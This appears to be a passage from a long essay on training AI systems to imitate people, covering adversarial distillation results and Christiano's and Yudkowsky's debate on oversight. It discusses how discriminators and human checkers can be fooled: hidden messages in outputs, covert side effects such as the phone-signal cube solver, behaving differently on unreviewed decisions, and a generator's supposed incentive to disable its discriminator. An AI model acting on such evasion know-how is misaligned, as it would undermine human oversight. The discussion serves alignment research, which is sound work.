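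Retrodiction can also be much harder to compute. Suppose H multiplies two large primes and writes down the product. An imitator can easily do the same. But to give a high probability to the number H wrote, it would have to recognize that number as a product of two primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do this without factoring it. Taylor and colleagues say that variational autoencoders, a kind of model suited to this scoring, can efficiently imitate people only with "reversible" algorithms. A generator in an adversarial game can use any algorithm.

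Supervised fine-tuning on a person's answers is a simple form of retrodiction, and it is routine for language models because they produce a probability for each successive word. Retrodiction becomes difficult again when a model reasons at length before it answers. The probability of H's answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are too many to add up. Adversarial training avoids this sum. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses it to teach a model to reason from only an expert's questions and answers, by training the model against a critic that learns to distinguish the model's answers from the expert's.

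### Adversarial training of language models

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who call their method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). They trained small open models, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, to imitate GPT-5-Chat, which outsiders can sample but whose probabilities they can't see. For training data, they collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts from real conversations.

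The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that produces a single score. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the teacher and one from the student, and its loss falls as the teacher's score rises relative to the student's. Chi and colleagues found that this pairwise loss worked better than the classic one described above. Training makes three passes through the data. In the first, the student trains by ordinary fine-tuning while the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. In the other two, the student writes eight answers to each prompt and is trained to make those that score above the group's average more likely, while the discriminator continues to train.

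GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then rated both that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's percentage of the combined ratings, so 50 means the two were rated equally. On held-out prompts from the same source, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 50.8 after GAD. The 14-billion-parameter student went from 50.0 to 50.6 with fine-tuning and 52.1 with GAD. On three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning helped little and sometimes lowered scores, while GAD improved every student. In nearly all comparisons, human raters also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and preferred the alternative less than 30% of the time.

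These gains are hard to interpret as better imitation, because the teacher scored only 51.7 and the 14-billion-parameter student outscored it on all four sets of prompts. More likely, the judge can't measure such small differences, or it rewards something other than likeness, possibly length. The teacher's answers to the main test prompts averaged 329 tokens (words or pieces of words), the fine-tuned student's 319 and the GAD student's 439. The fine-tuned student also shared more short sequences of words with the teacher than the GAD student did. By these two simple measures GAD produced the less faithful copy, yet the judge scored it higher. Chi and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning memorizes local phrasing while GAD learns the teacher's overall style. They also chose which version of each student to report partly by its GPT-4o score, which may have made the results look somewhat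 better than they were.

Ma and colleagues at Meta AI retested GAD with the same teacher responses, two students and three judges. In standard GAD, the discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers. If a student moves from false answers to unhelpful refusals, the discriminator no longer trains on false answers, its scores for them drift, and the student may go back to giving them. Ma and colleagues therefore also tried filling half of each batch with the student's earlier answers. Abbeel and Ng guarded against the same problem in 2004 by comparing the expert with every policy so far.

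| Student | Judge | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
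| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

GAD beat fine-tuning in all six rows, by 0.1 to 2.4 points, and the earlier answers added another 1 to 2 points. The rows share the same prompts, so they are not independent tests. The advantage is small for a method that requires training a second model and running reinforcement learning. *SODA* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on the teacher's text as the standard approach when only text is available.

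Researchers have also begun to use the method on robots again. *TAD* (2026) trains a robot's control model against a discriminator, using a fixed set of a teacher's runs. The student's actions change what it observes next, and its behavior may at first bear little resemblance to the teacher's. This setting is closer to the block-stacking case than chat is, because a chatbot that can't match GPT-5-Chat can still produce a fluent answer of roughly the right kind.

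### How strong the discriminator has to be

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that adversarial training of powerful systems requires a discriminator that is at least as intelligent as the generator and that its designers can trust. He saw no easier way to find such a discriminator than to solve the original problem of finding a trustworthy AI. He soon added that he might see a way to make adversarial training work, but he expected that version to fail for imperfect imitations.

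Christiano instead concluded from experiments with adversarial networks that the two models need to stay at roughly the same level. The GAD results weakly support this. When Chi and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, its score on the main test fell from 48.9 to 47.8. Giving the 7-billion-parameter student a discriminator twice its size lowered its score from 50.8 to 50.5, a drop small enough to be chance. Preparing the discriminator mattered more, since a 7-billion-parameter student whose discriminator skipped the first pass through the data scored 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

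The two positions are compatible, since Yudkowsky was concerned with what the discriminator would miss and Christiano with whether the generator would learn anything. If the discriminator can always identify the generator's answers, its scores may give little information about which answers are closer to being right. A discriminator at the generator's level gives more useful feedback but misses more. A designer could train with an evenly matched discriminator and have a stronger system inspect the finished imitator. This still requires a trusted stronger system, and Yudkowsky asked where it would come from. Christiano's answer is amplification, since H working with many copies of X should be more capable than the single new model she is inspecting.

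Greater capability may not be enough, as the encrypted messages show. Christiano gives a more ordinary example, in which an imitator that has to draw an original picture instead modifies an existing one. The imitator needs only one picture to do this, but a checker would have to compare the result with every picture that exists. Training on approval has an advantage here over adversarial imitation, because an overseer rating the drawing could ask to see how the imitator made it. A discriminator can't have that information, because a record of the imitator's internal workings would immediately reveal which picture was the imitator's.

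Xiao and colleagues remove the separate discriminator because they consider adversarial training inefficient and unstable. Their method uses the language model as its own classifier. It scores an answer by how much more likely the new version of the model is to give that answer than the previous version was. Training raises this score on the demonstrator's answers and lowers it on answers that the previous version wrote. This design makes the generator and discriminator evenly matched, but it also makes Yudkowsky's condition harder to meet, since a designer who doesn't trust the generator has no independent model to rely on instead.

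### Whether judging is easier than producing

Adversarial imitation relies on the idea that recognizing a good answer takes less ability than writing one. This is clearly true of Sudoku but false of the copied picture, and most tasks that H would work on fall somewhere in between.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, was an early attempt to measure the difference. They trained language models to criticize summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also proposed comparing three abilities in the same model: writing a good answer, telling a good answer from a bad one, and explaining what is wrong with the bad one. Their measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that didn't appear in their criticisms. A discriminator might therefore correctly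 give an answer a low score without anyone being able to find out why.

Those models are several generations old, but recent results are also mixed. Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on a student's answers, froze it, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's but scored well. The discriminator could judge the answers it had trained on, but not the ones the student had optimized against it. A discriminator that kept training did not fail in this way over the whole run, which suggests that judging answers is easier than producing them only if the discriminator keeps training alongside the student.

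Even a discriminator that keeps learning can fall behind the imitator. Ma and colleagues tested theirs before each of 748 updates in one run of standard GAD, on pairs of one teacher answer and one new student answer. In six of these tests, it picked the teacher's answer in fewer than half of the pairs, and its lowest accuracy was 41.4%. This weakens the advantage that the Sudoku example gives the discriminator. High accuracy means that the imitation is bad, but accuracy near 50% may mean either that the imitation is good or that the discriminator is behind.

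A discriminator can also learn to judge style instead of reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this may happen when a critic is trained to separate an expert's reasoning from a model's. If H writes "roughly" where X writes "approximately", the critic can tell them apart by that word alone, and X gains more by changing the word than by checking the maintenance costs. To keep style from identifying the good examples, the paper counts the model's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's answer, and counts the expert's reasoning as bad if errors have been inserted. But the method needs final answers that it can compare, and it accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. For a question such as which transit design is better overall, a matching answer would be weak evidence of good reasoning.

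### People as discriminators

The Turing test is the same game with a person as the discriminator. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this version with five-minute conversations in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked it 36% of the time without the persona, and they picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

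A perfect imitation would have scored 50%. The interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they could have identified the machine 73% of the time by reversing their choices. GPT-4.5 was therefore still distinguishable from the people it was competing with, and seemed more human to the interrogators than those people did. A discriminator in adversarial training would have learned this from feedback and changed its scores, but the interrogators had no such training.

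The test is also much easier than the one an imitator of H would face. GPT-4.5 only had to convince a stranger in a short chat that it was human. H′, which stands in for H during training, has to choose the same subquestions as H and weigh the replies as she would. Only a judge who knew H's work well could tell whether it had done so, and even that judge would miss any differences that people can't detect.

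## Having the person work in a way the imitator can copy

In the training methods described so far, the person does the task as she normally would, and the imitator has to learn to copy her. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, Christiano asks the person to adapt too. She still does the task properly, but chooses a way of doing it that the machine can copy.

Christiano wanted a middle course between training a system on a person's approval and training it to imitate her. Approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the person rating them, while imitation suits systems strong enough to reproduce what people do. But real systems have uneven abilities, and one might learn to manipulate its user well before it could imitate her. In *Against mimicry*, also on Arbital, Christiano says the only response he really understands to a failing imitator is to fall back on maximization,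 which means training the machine to get good outcomes or high ratings. Meeting halfway is an attempt to repair imitation instead.

### A game for three

Christiano calls the person Hugh, the imitator Arthur and the discriminator Eva. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses which output came from whom. Arthur only tries to pass for Hugh, while Hugh has to do the task and, within that limit, tries to pass for Arthur. The task might be to write an explanatory document of a certain quality, and nobody needs a formal test for that quality. The rounds continue until Eva can't tell the other two apart, Hugh can't do the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh.

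The rule that Hugh must succeed matters because, without it, Hugh and Arthur could both drop the blocks in every trial. Eva would then be unable to tell them apart, even though neither had stacked the blocks.

In the original block-stacking case, Arthur did best by always collapsing the pile. Eva then scored a fast stack, which only Hugh could manage, at 1 and a collapse at 0.048. Now suppose Hugh is free to slow down, and let d be whatever score Eva gives a slow stack. If d is below 1, Hugh looks more like Arthur when he stacks slowly than when he stacks fast. If d is above 0.048, Arthur looks more like Hugh when it stacks slowly than when it collapses the pile. Every possible d meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one of the two always has a reason to start stacking slowly, and the bad outcome is no longer stable. (Christiano describes the game in words, and the calculations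 here are not his.)

Even a modest change in how Hugh works has a large effect on Arthur. Suppose Hugh stacks fast in 85% of trials, stacks slowly in 10% and collapses the pile in 5%. Adversarial training minimizes Jensen–Shannon divergence, and Arthur's best imitation by that measure keeps Hugh's two-to-one ratio of slow stacks to collapses, so Arthur stacks slowly in two thirds of its trials. If Hugh always works slowly and still collapses the pile in 5% of trials, Arthur's best imitation is to stack slowly in 95% of trials. This matches Hugh's distribution exactly, so Eva scores every trial at 0.5.

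By that point Eva is hardly needed to train Arthur, because ordinary fine-tuning on Hugh's slow demonstrations would also teach Arthur to stack slowly. But Eva's guesses help Hugh by showing him that his speed gives him away. He might have worked this out himself with blocks, but in a harder task he might have no idea which features of his work Arthur can't reproduce.

Meeting halfway also helps with the transit verdicts, where X could only bluff because H never gave an honest partial answer. If H instead writes that the choice depends on maintenance costs that someone still has to estimate, X can copy that exactly. This satisfies the rules only if a partial answer counts as doing the task, so someone has to set a standard that X can meet and that still ensures a useful answer.

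### The intersection

Christiano claims that the game can teach Arthur any task that the *intersection* of Hugh and Arthur can do. Roughly, this is a system that can do something only if both of them can do it in the same way. His exact definition depends on what Eva can learn: the intersection can achieve a task unless Eva can learn to divide the ways of achieving it into two sets, labelled "Hugh" and "Arthur", such that Hugh can't learn to succeed in any way from the "Arthur" set and Arthur can't learn to succeed in any way from the "Hugh" set.

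The argument for the claim starts from a case where play has settled and Arthur still fails at the task. Hugh always succeeds, because the rules require it, and by assumption Eva can tell success from failure, so Eva can tell Hugh from Arthur. Its classifier also labels each way of succeeding as "Hugh" or "Arthur", including ways that neither player is using. If Arthur could succeed in a way labelled "Hugh", it would switch and fool Eva. If Hugh could succeed in a way labelled "Arthur", he would switch too. Neither has switched, so neither can, and Eva has found the kind of division that the definition rules out. Training can therefore fail only when the intersection can't do the task.

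This is a sketch of a proof, and the block-stacking case exposes one of its gaps. The argument works only if every failure counts as evidence of Arthur, but Hugh's stacks occasionally collapse too, which allowed Arthur to earn some credit by failing. Discarding Hugh's failed trials would fix this, provided he notices when he has failed. The definition also covers which ways of succeeding each player can reach, but not how reliably each player succeeds. If Arthur stacks slowly but succeeds in only 80% of trials, against Hugh's 95%, Eva would identify the source of a single trial 57.5% of the time, which is slightly better than guessing. Arthur still gains by succeeding as often as it can.

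Sometimes the intersection is empty even though each player is capable. In Christiano's example, Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling. Eva puts walking in one set and crawling in the other, and neither player can do what is in the other's set, so the intersection contains no way of moving. Training then gives Arthur no reason to crawl, since Eva will recognize him as easily when he crawls as when he stays still.

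If Eva saw only where each player started and finished, walking and crawling would look the same to her, and Arthur could learn to cross the room. A less observant discriminator can therefore make more tasks learnable, but it is also easier to satisfy with bad work. The designer has to decide which differences Eva should be unable to see, as when leaving speed out of the comparison for the robot that stacks blocks.

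### What has to hold for the game to work

If Eva can't tell a well-reasoned transit report from one that is only fluent, Arthur can match everything Eva notices and still fail at the task. Christiano intends the game for tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, and the evidence on whether judging is easier was mixed even when the demonstrator didn't adapt. A demonstrator who adapts may make judging harder. For example, if Arthur leaves out its calculations and Hugh starts leaving out his, Eva can't use them to find mistakes.

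Hugh must also be able to find out what Eva has learned. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn to. In it, Christiano compares his game with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method. Eva may adopt the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. Arthur then chases stars it can't catch and scores very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human by playing differently. Christiano proposes that Hugh discover the rule, stop collecting stars, and keep trying to score as high as he can. Eva then has to look for another difference, and the process repeats.

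Abbeel and Ng's classifier was a weighted sum of features, so Hugh could simply read the weights. He can't do that with a large neural network. Christiano suggests giving him detailed feedback so he can learn by trial and error, using a discriminator with a transparent model, or training the discriminator to explain its judgments. Hugh could also get help producing the demonstration. He might steer an avatar with instructions such as "move to point X", leaving the detailed movements to the machine. Or an optimization procedure could search for a route through the game that is close to Hugh's own and that Eva classifies as Arthur's.

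That last suggestion carries a risk, because a demonstration might fool Eva even if Arthur can't copy it. Small changes that don't matter to the task can often fool a neural network. A search might find a route that still includes the jump Arthur can't make, but adds a meaningless wobble that Eva associates with Arthur. Hugh would then seem to have adapted to Arthur's abilities without having made the task any easier.

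Reaching an equilibrium is a separate problem. Training Eva against Arthur's earlier strategies as well as the latest keeps the two from cycling, and Christiano would add a reward for being unpredictable. He also notes that Hugh and Arthur form a team against Eva, and that the order of moves doesn't change the essential character of a game between two teams. Eva can therefore commit to a classifier first, and Hugh can study that one instead of considering every classifier Eva might learn.

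With the classic loss, Eva's average loss is the sum of a part that depends only on what Hugh does and a part that depends only on what Arthur does. If neither of them can gain by changing alone, they can't gain by changing together either. So in the ideal case, whenever they have some common way of succeeding, Eva can do no better than guess which of them she is seeing at any true equilibrium. But the players still have to find that equilibrium, and Arthur may never happen to try a slow stack. Adversarial training can also take hundreds of updates, and nobody is going to rethink how she compares transit designs that many times. Christiano expects this problem to shrink as systems improve, because a learner that can predict where the game is heading needs few rounds or none.

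Christiano's case for safety is that Arthur and Eva only try to win a guessing game and don't optimize for effects in the world, while Hugh does all the planning for the task. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Eva also provides some protection. Hugh is very unlikely to do something catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, it will attribute that action to Arthur. This gives Arthur a reason to avoid such actions, and the designer can also block any action that Eva judges to be probably Arthur's.

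This protection covers only what Eva can recognize and what Hugh insists on. Hugh is under pressure to behave like Arthur in every way he doesn't consider part of the task. If Arthur tends to leave risks out of its reports, and Hugh thinks the task is only to recommend the better design, he may leave them out too. To prevent this, he has to consider the warning about a risky tunnel part of the task.

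### Consulting the person on a sample of decisions

Playing the full game for every task would take a lot of Hugh's time, so Christiano describes a version in which Arthur works mostly alone and the game takes place only occasionally. He calls the general approach *counterfactual oversight*, because Arthur acts as if a person might examine each decision.

Arthur receives enough data to understand the situation, including what its users want, and proposes an action. Usually the system carries out the action, but sometimes it pauses first, either at random or because another system suspects a mistake. Hugh gets time to understand the situation and Eva receives the same data as Arthur, but neither sees Arthur's proposal. Hugh can question Eva about how it will judge, and can call on other AI assistants. He then produces his own action, which must be something he would want Arthur to do and should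 also look like something Arthur chose.

Eva now sees both actions and guesses which is whose. Eva receives a payoff of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and Arthur receives the opposite. Arthur chooses each action to maximize its expected payoff in the current round, assuming the round takes place. That expected payoff is zero when Hugh and Arthur are indistinguishable. If Arthur stacks blocks successfully in 80% of trials and Hugh in 95%, Eva is right 57.5% of the time, so Arthur's expected payoff is −0.15.

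Hugh shouldn't see Arthur's proposal, because he could then submit the same action whenever it was tolerable. Eva would be unable to tell their actions apart, and Arthur would learn only to produce tolerable ones. If Hugh has to predict what Arthur can do, he can still hold Arthur to the best work they can both do.

If Hugh reviews one decision in 1,000, his labour falls by a factor of 1,000, but so does the number of training examples Arthur gets. This version therefore suits learners that can generalize from a few examples. It also relies on Arthur not knowing in advance which decisions Hugh will review, at least if Arthur is capable of behaving differently in the rest.

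### Two objections from Cohen

Michael Cohen, who doubted that good prediction would fail in the block-stacking case, was not persuaded by the remedy either. Christiano had hoped to combine the advantages of approval and imitation, but Cohen thought that the scheme, as he understood it, came closer to combining their disadvantages, or at least did no better than imitation.

He has a point about capability. The intersection can do only what Hugh and Arthur can both do, and Christiano himself says it may be significantly weaker than either. If Arthur has found an excellent way to compare transit designs, but no person could carry it out, the game will never reward that method, whereas training on approval might.

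Meeting halfway can do better than imitation when Arthur can't copy Hugh's usual way of working but could copy another way that Hugh is able to adopt. Imitation can then produce a robot that drops the blocks every time, while meeting halfway produces one that stacks them slowly. If Arthur can already copy Hugh's usual way, Eva can't tell them apart, Hugh has no reason to change, and the two methods give the same result. Meeting halfway also restores some of the copycat's promise, because a machine restricted to its user's behaviour can be useful once that behaviour includes slow stacking.

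Cohen would presumably reply that a good enough predictor doesn't need the person to work in a way it can copy, which fits the confidence in advanced imitators that Cohen and Hutter later expressed. But when the demonstrator is an amplified system, even a good predictor eventually lacks the capacity to imitate it. The demonstrator then has to simplify its work, or the model will produce work that only looks competent.

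Cohen's second objection was that a generator whose goal is to fool the discriminator has an incentive to take over the world and shut the discriminator off. He soon partly withdrew this, because a generator in an ordinary adversarial network encounters the discriminator only through updates to its own weights and has no belief that the discriminator's output depends on the state of the world. He added that the incentive might return, depending on how the discriminator works inside, but he wasn't sure.

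The version with sampled decisions partly answers this. Eva judges the action before it is carried out, so it can't affect the verdict by changing anything outside the game. Arthur's objective also covers only the current round, so it gives Arthur no reason to try to influence later ones. But the action can still influence Eva, because Eva has to read it. A document might contain a passage that exploits a flaw in the discriminator, and if Hugh's documents don't, the deception would work because Eva misreads it. These points also concern only the objective Arthur trains on, and a sufficiently capable model might end up pursuing something else, whatever the payoffs were.

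### Getting beyond what both can do

A system that can do only what Hugh and Arthur can both do is of limited use, so Christiano combines the game with amplification. Hugh first trains Arthur on those shared tasks, then uses copies of the trained Arthur to help him demonstrate for the next one.

Suppose H has used copies of X to help her compare two transit designs overall. If the next X can't copy her full comparison, she simplifies it until X can, perhaps by comparing the designs on fewer grounds. Each round of amplification lets the demonstrator do more, but the model still has to produce its answer in one call. Amplification can therefore remove the limits of the human, Hugh, but leave those of the model, Arthur. This is why Christiano describes it as a way to get from the intersection of their capabilities to all of Arthur's.

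Christiano was less certain of this process than of the similar one for approval, which he considered less subtle. One likely difficulty is that every assistant adds ways in which Hugh's work may differ from Arthur's. If Hugh assembled a report from 50 consultations, he might cross-check figures that a single call could not compare, and Eva would learn to look for the cross-checking. But assistants can also make imitation easier. When Hugh plans a route and a copy of Arthur carries out the steps, each step is something Arthur can do. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano suspected that his approach could make full use of whatever abilities AI systems have, but called this a big open question.

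### Fitting demonstrations to students

Christiano also remarked that researchers already meet their systems halfway, though they don't call it that, by choosing tasks the systems can do and demonstrating them in ways the systems can imitate. Researchers can now use language models to measure whether this helps, because they can easily vary a teacher's demonstrations and see what a smaller student learns.

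Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten student models on worked solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long solutions, full of reflection and second thoughts, with short ones from a model of the same size. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

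| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Larger teacher | Smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students learned more from the simpler demonstrations, while the larger ones learned more from the harder demonstrations. The words whose likelihood changed most in training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "but", so a small student may learn to sound like a careful reasoner without reasoning carefully. Li and colleagues got the best results for the 3-billion-parameter student by mixing the two kinds of demonstration. It averaged 45.9 with one long solution for every four short ones.

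These comparisons have a serious problem. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the experiment and also tested the students before any training. In most configurations, training made the students worse. So the better-fitted demonstrations may often have just harmed the students less, without teaching them anything useful.

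Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and let each teacher contribute every problem it had solved correctly. Training now helped on most of the tasks. When they varied the teacher's size, training helped consistently on 11 tasks, and on 8 of those there was still some sign that the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher. When they varied the length of the solutions, only 2 of 10 tasks showed the corresponding pattern. Where one teacher was much better than the other at a task, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. These results come mostly from single runs on small test sets, but they suggest that simplifying has a downside and that a demonstrator should not do it by default. Hugh is supposed to use Eva's guesses to judge when simplifying is necessary.

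Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher to write explanations its student could follow, which is a less crude way to suit the student than choosing between two ready-made teachers. The teacher, a model with 7 billion parameters, receives a problem and its solution and writes an explanation that connects them. The first part of its reward is higher when the explanation makes the student more likely to produce the correct solution. This alone would reward the teacher for just repeating the solution, so the second part penalizes the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each word of the explanation. The teacher has the solution when it computes its probabilities, while the student's depend only on the problem and the explanation so far. Steps that are unlikely under the student's probabilities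 therefore lower the reward.

This is close to Hugh's task in the game. The teacher has to reach the right solution by steps that the student might have taken. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 17,000 of these explanations averaged 49.5 on three tests of mathematics and science. A student trained on cleaned-up reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, averaged 46.6, and the model averaged 39.2 before this training. (On one of the three tests, one problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little.) With 1,000 examples, the difference was larger, 47.4 against 42.4.

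To check the reward directly, Cetin and colleagues wrote 16 explanations of each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation above 0.89. But explanations fitted to a 7-billion-parameter student also worked for a 32-billion-parameter student, which averaged 73.2 when trained on them and 71.5 when trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. So some of the benefit probably comes from clear explanation in general and has little to do with a particular student's limits.

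Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, leave the teacher unchanged and train a second model to rewrite its reasoning. The rewriter gets more reward when the student could have predicted the rewritten steps, and when those steps lead the student to much the same answers as the original did. It gets no reward if the result still contains an abandoned approach, and the teacher's final answer is kept as it was. Luo and colleagues report that students learned more from the rewritten reasoning than from the original, with substantial gains on unfamiliar kinds of problem. A rewriter like this could spare Hugh the work of understanding Eva, since he could do the task in his own way and then check the rewritten version. But removing his dead ends would also remove the evidence of how he notices a mistake, which an imitator of H may need to learn.

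A student that has learned from polished demonstrations still has to continue from its own clumsy attempts. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) trains the teacher on this situation. The student writes the first part of a solution, and the teacher earns its reward by continuing from there to the correct answer, without starting again. In the block-stacking case, this would mean Hugh taking over the robot's controls halfway through a trial.

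Fitting the help to the student can also go wrong if the reward measures the wrong thing. In *WST* (2025), a teacher model is rewarded when its instructions improve a student model's performance over what the student manages alone. The student can see the instructions as it works, so this measures how well it performs with help. Tutoring needs a stricter measure. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reports that rewarding a tutor for a student's learning gain is right but insufficient, because how learning is measured determines whether the tutor earns more reward by teaching or by just telling the student the answer. The student in those experiments was a single frozen language model, so the tutor might fit its explanations too closely to that model's particular mistakes.

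Cetin and colleagues also computed their rewards from a student that wasn't learning, and they leave training teacher and student together to future work. That would be closer to Christiano's proposal, but it would still lack Eva, the discriminator. The adversarial methods for language models do train a student against a discriminator, but they keep the teacher's answers fixed. No published experiment appears to have tested the full three-player game, with a demonstrator who adapts, an imitator that learns and a discriminator that guides them both. The demonstrators that did adapt were also models, mostly working on problems with known answers. No one has measured whether a person can learn from a discriminator to work differently, or how much competence she would have to give up.

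## Whether an inexact imitation keeps the person's good conduct

An imitator that loses some of a person's competence can still be useful if it keeps her good conduct, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would. In his exchange with Christiano, he argued that training a system on its results leaves room for harmful side effects, while an exact copy of a good person would avoid that risk. Only a very powerful system could make an exact copy, however, and a weaker system's rougher copy may not give the same protection.

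### Doing X and only X

Yudkowsky calls this the *X-and-only-X problem*. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube in few moves. It can easily test for this property, X, by running each program on scrambled cubes and counting the moves. One program gets a perfect score, but it also uses the computer's memory in a rhythm that makes the hardware give off mobile-phone signals. The company wanted a program that solves the cube and has no other purpose, but it can't test for that because it can't list in advance everything else a program might do.

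A less careful rival can train for X alone and start right away. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a careful project. In Christiano's slightly different account of the cause, training for X selects only for X, but heavy selection can produce a system that itself pursues some Y, and its actions then serve both.

Exact copying avoids the problem. If a trustworthy programmer would write a cube solver that sends no phone signals, a perfect copy of her would too, even if nobody had thought of them beforehand. Christiano agreed with this argument.

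Yudkowsky believed that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them, so he concluded that an exact imitator would have to be a superintelligence. The scheme is supposed to give its designers a powerful system they can trust, but they would need a powerful system they had no reason to trust before they could start. Other developers might also build something dangerous while they were working on it. A weaker imitator avoids both problems but is inexact, and how much protection the person's good conduct still provides depends on how the imitator differs from the person.

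### Three kinds of inexactness

An imitator's outputs might be a small numerical distance from the person's. Yudkowsky considered Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers, and expected the protection to disappear quickly against a clever adversary. The pictures with hidden messages show why, though the figures here are not his. Suppose a grey picture has a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Replacing the lowest-order bit of every pixel with part of a secret message changes about half the pixels by one level, which puts the new picture about 707 from the original. Brightening every pixel by one level puts it 1,000 away. By this measure, a picture that hides about 20,000 words of text is a better imitation than one that is imperceptibly too bright.

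Alternatively, the imitator might behave exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower. Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly safe, because a slightly duller Christiano wouldn't hide phone signals in a cube solver either. An imitator of H with this flaw would overlook some costs of a transit design but wouldn't favour a builder. But the designers would have to know that this was the imitator's only difference from the person, and current imitators don't differ from people in just one such way. The digital twins of survey participants were stereotyped and too rational, and critics of Centaur complained that it remembered too many digits.

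Finally, the imitator might be good enough that a human judge can't tell it from the person. Yudkowsky thought the protection would then be gone completely, because the imitator could have any harmful property that the judge can't detect. For example, someone who read the cube solver's code might well miss the phone signals. Passing the Turing test is therefore little evidence of a system's good conduct.

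The size of an error in an imitation does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is, because a large random error may do no harm, while a tiny one can be dangerous if it serves some purpose.

### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky writes D for the degree of imperfection a scheme allows. A *D-imitation* is a copy of a person with that much imperfection, and a *DD-imitation* is an equally imperfect copy of a system built from D-imitations. In the transit example, the first model that learns H's answers is a D-imitation. The next model, trained on data produced by a group of such models, is a DD-imitation. It can lose H's good conduct by copying the group badly, or by faithfully copying a group that has already lost it.

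He wrote that he would take a practical interest in amplification if he believed four things. The first is that developers can build systems able to learn both kinds of imitation before some other AI causes a catastrophe. The second is that both kinds robustly preserve the goodness of the people they copy. The third is that many D-imitations together can perform a *pivotal act*, meaning something drastic enough to end the danger from other AI projects, while the alignment of the parts still makes the whole aligned, and that a DD-imitation keeps this property. The fourth is that the designers can get faithful imitations out of AI systems they have no reason to trust.

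He set demanding terms for the last of these. The method could rely on a trusted discriminator only if someone explained where to find one. It should need only about 100 trustworthy people and slow the work by a factor closer to 20 than to a million. Christiano thought even a factor of 10 would almost certainly doom the approach.

Yudkowsky also estimated how hard it would be to catch a dishonest imitator by comparing it with real people. In his example, a group of imitators exchanges a quadrillion messages, and an adversary could corrupt the result by tampering with a billion of them. A dishonest imitator then needs to move only a millionth of its probability from honest messages to harmful ones. Each comparison with a real person's message lowers its log-odds by about a millionth of a nat, so a million comparisons lower its odds by a factor of only 2.7. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against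 it takes about 7 million comparisons, and Yudkowsky doubled this to allow for lucky guesses among a million candidate imitators. If each comparison takes a person one day, 14 million would take about 38,000 years of work.

Christiano's best guess was that a fixed number of comparisons per bad imitator would be enough under plausible assumptions. He called this a tricky mathematical problem but not a frightening one. In any case, he had become pessimistic about training many imitators and checking them against each other, and was relying on other methods.

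### Christiano's replies

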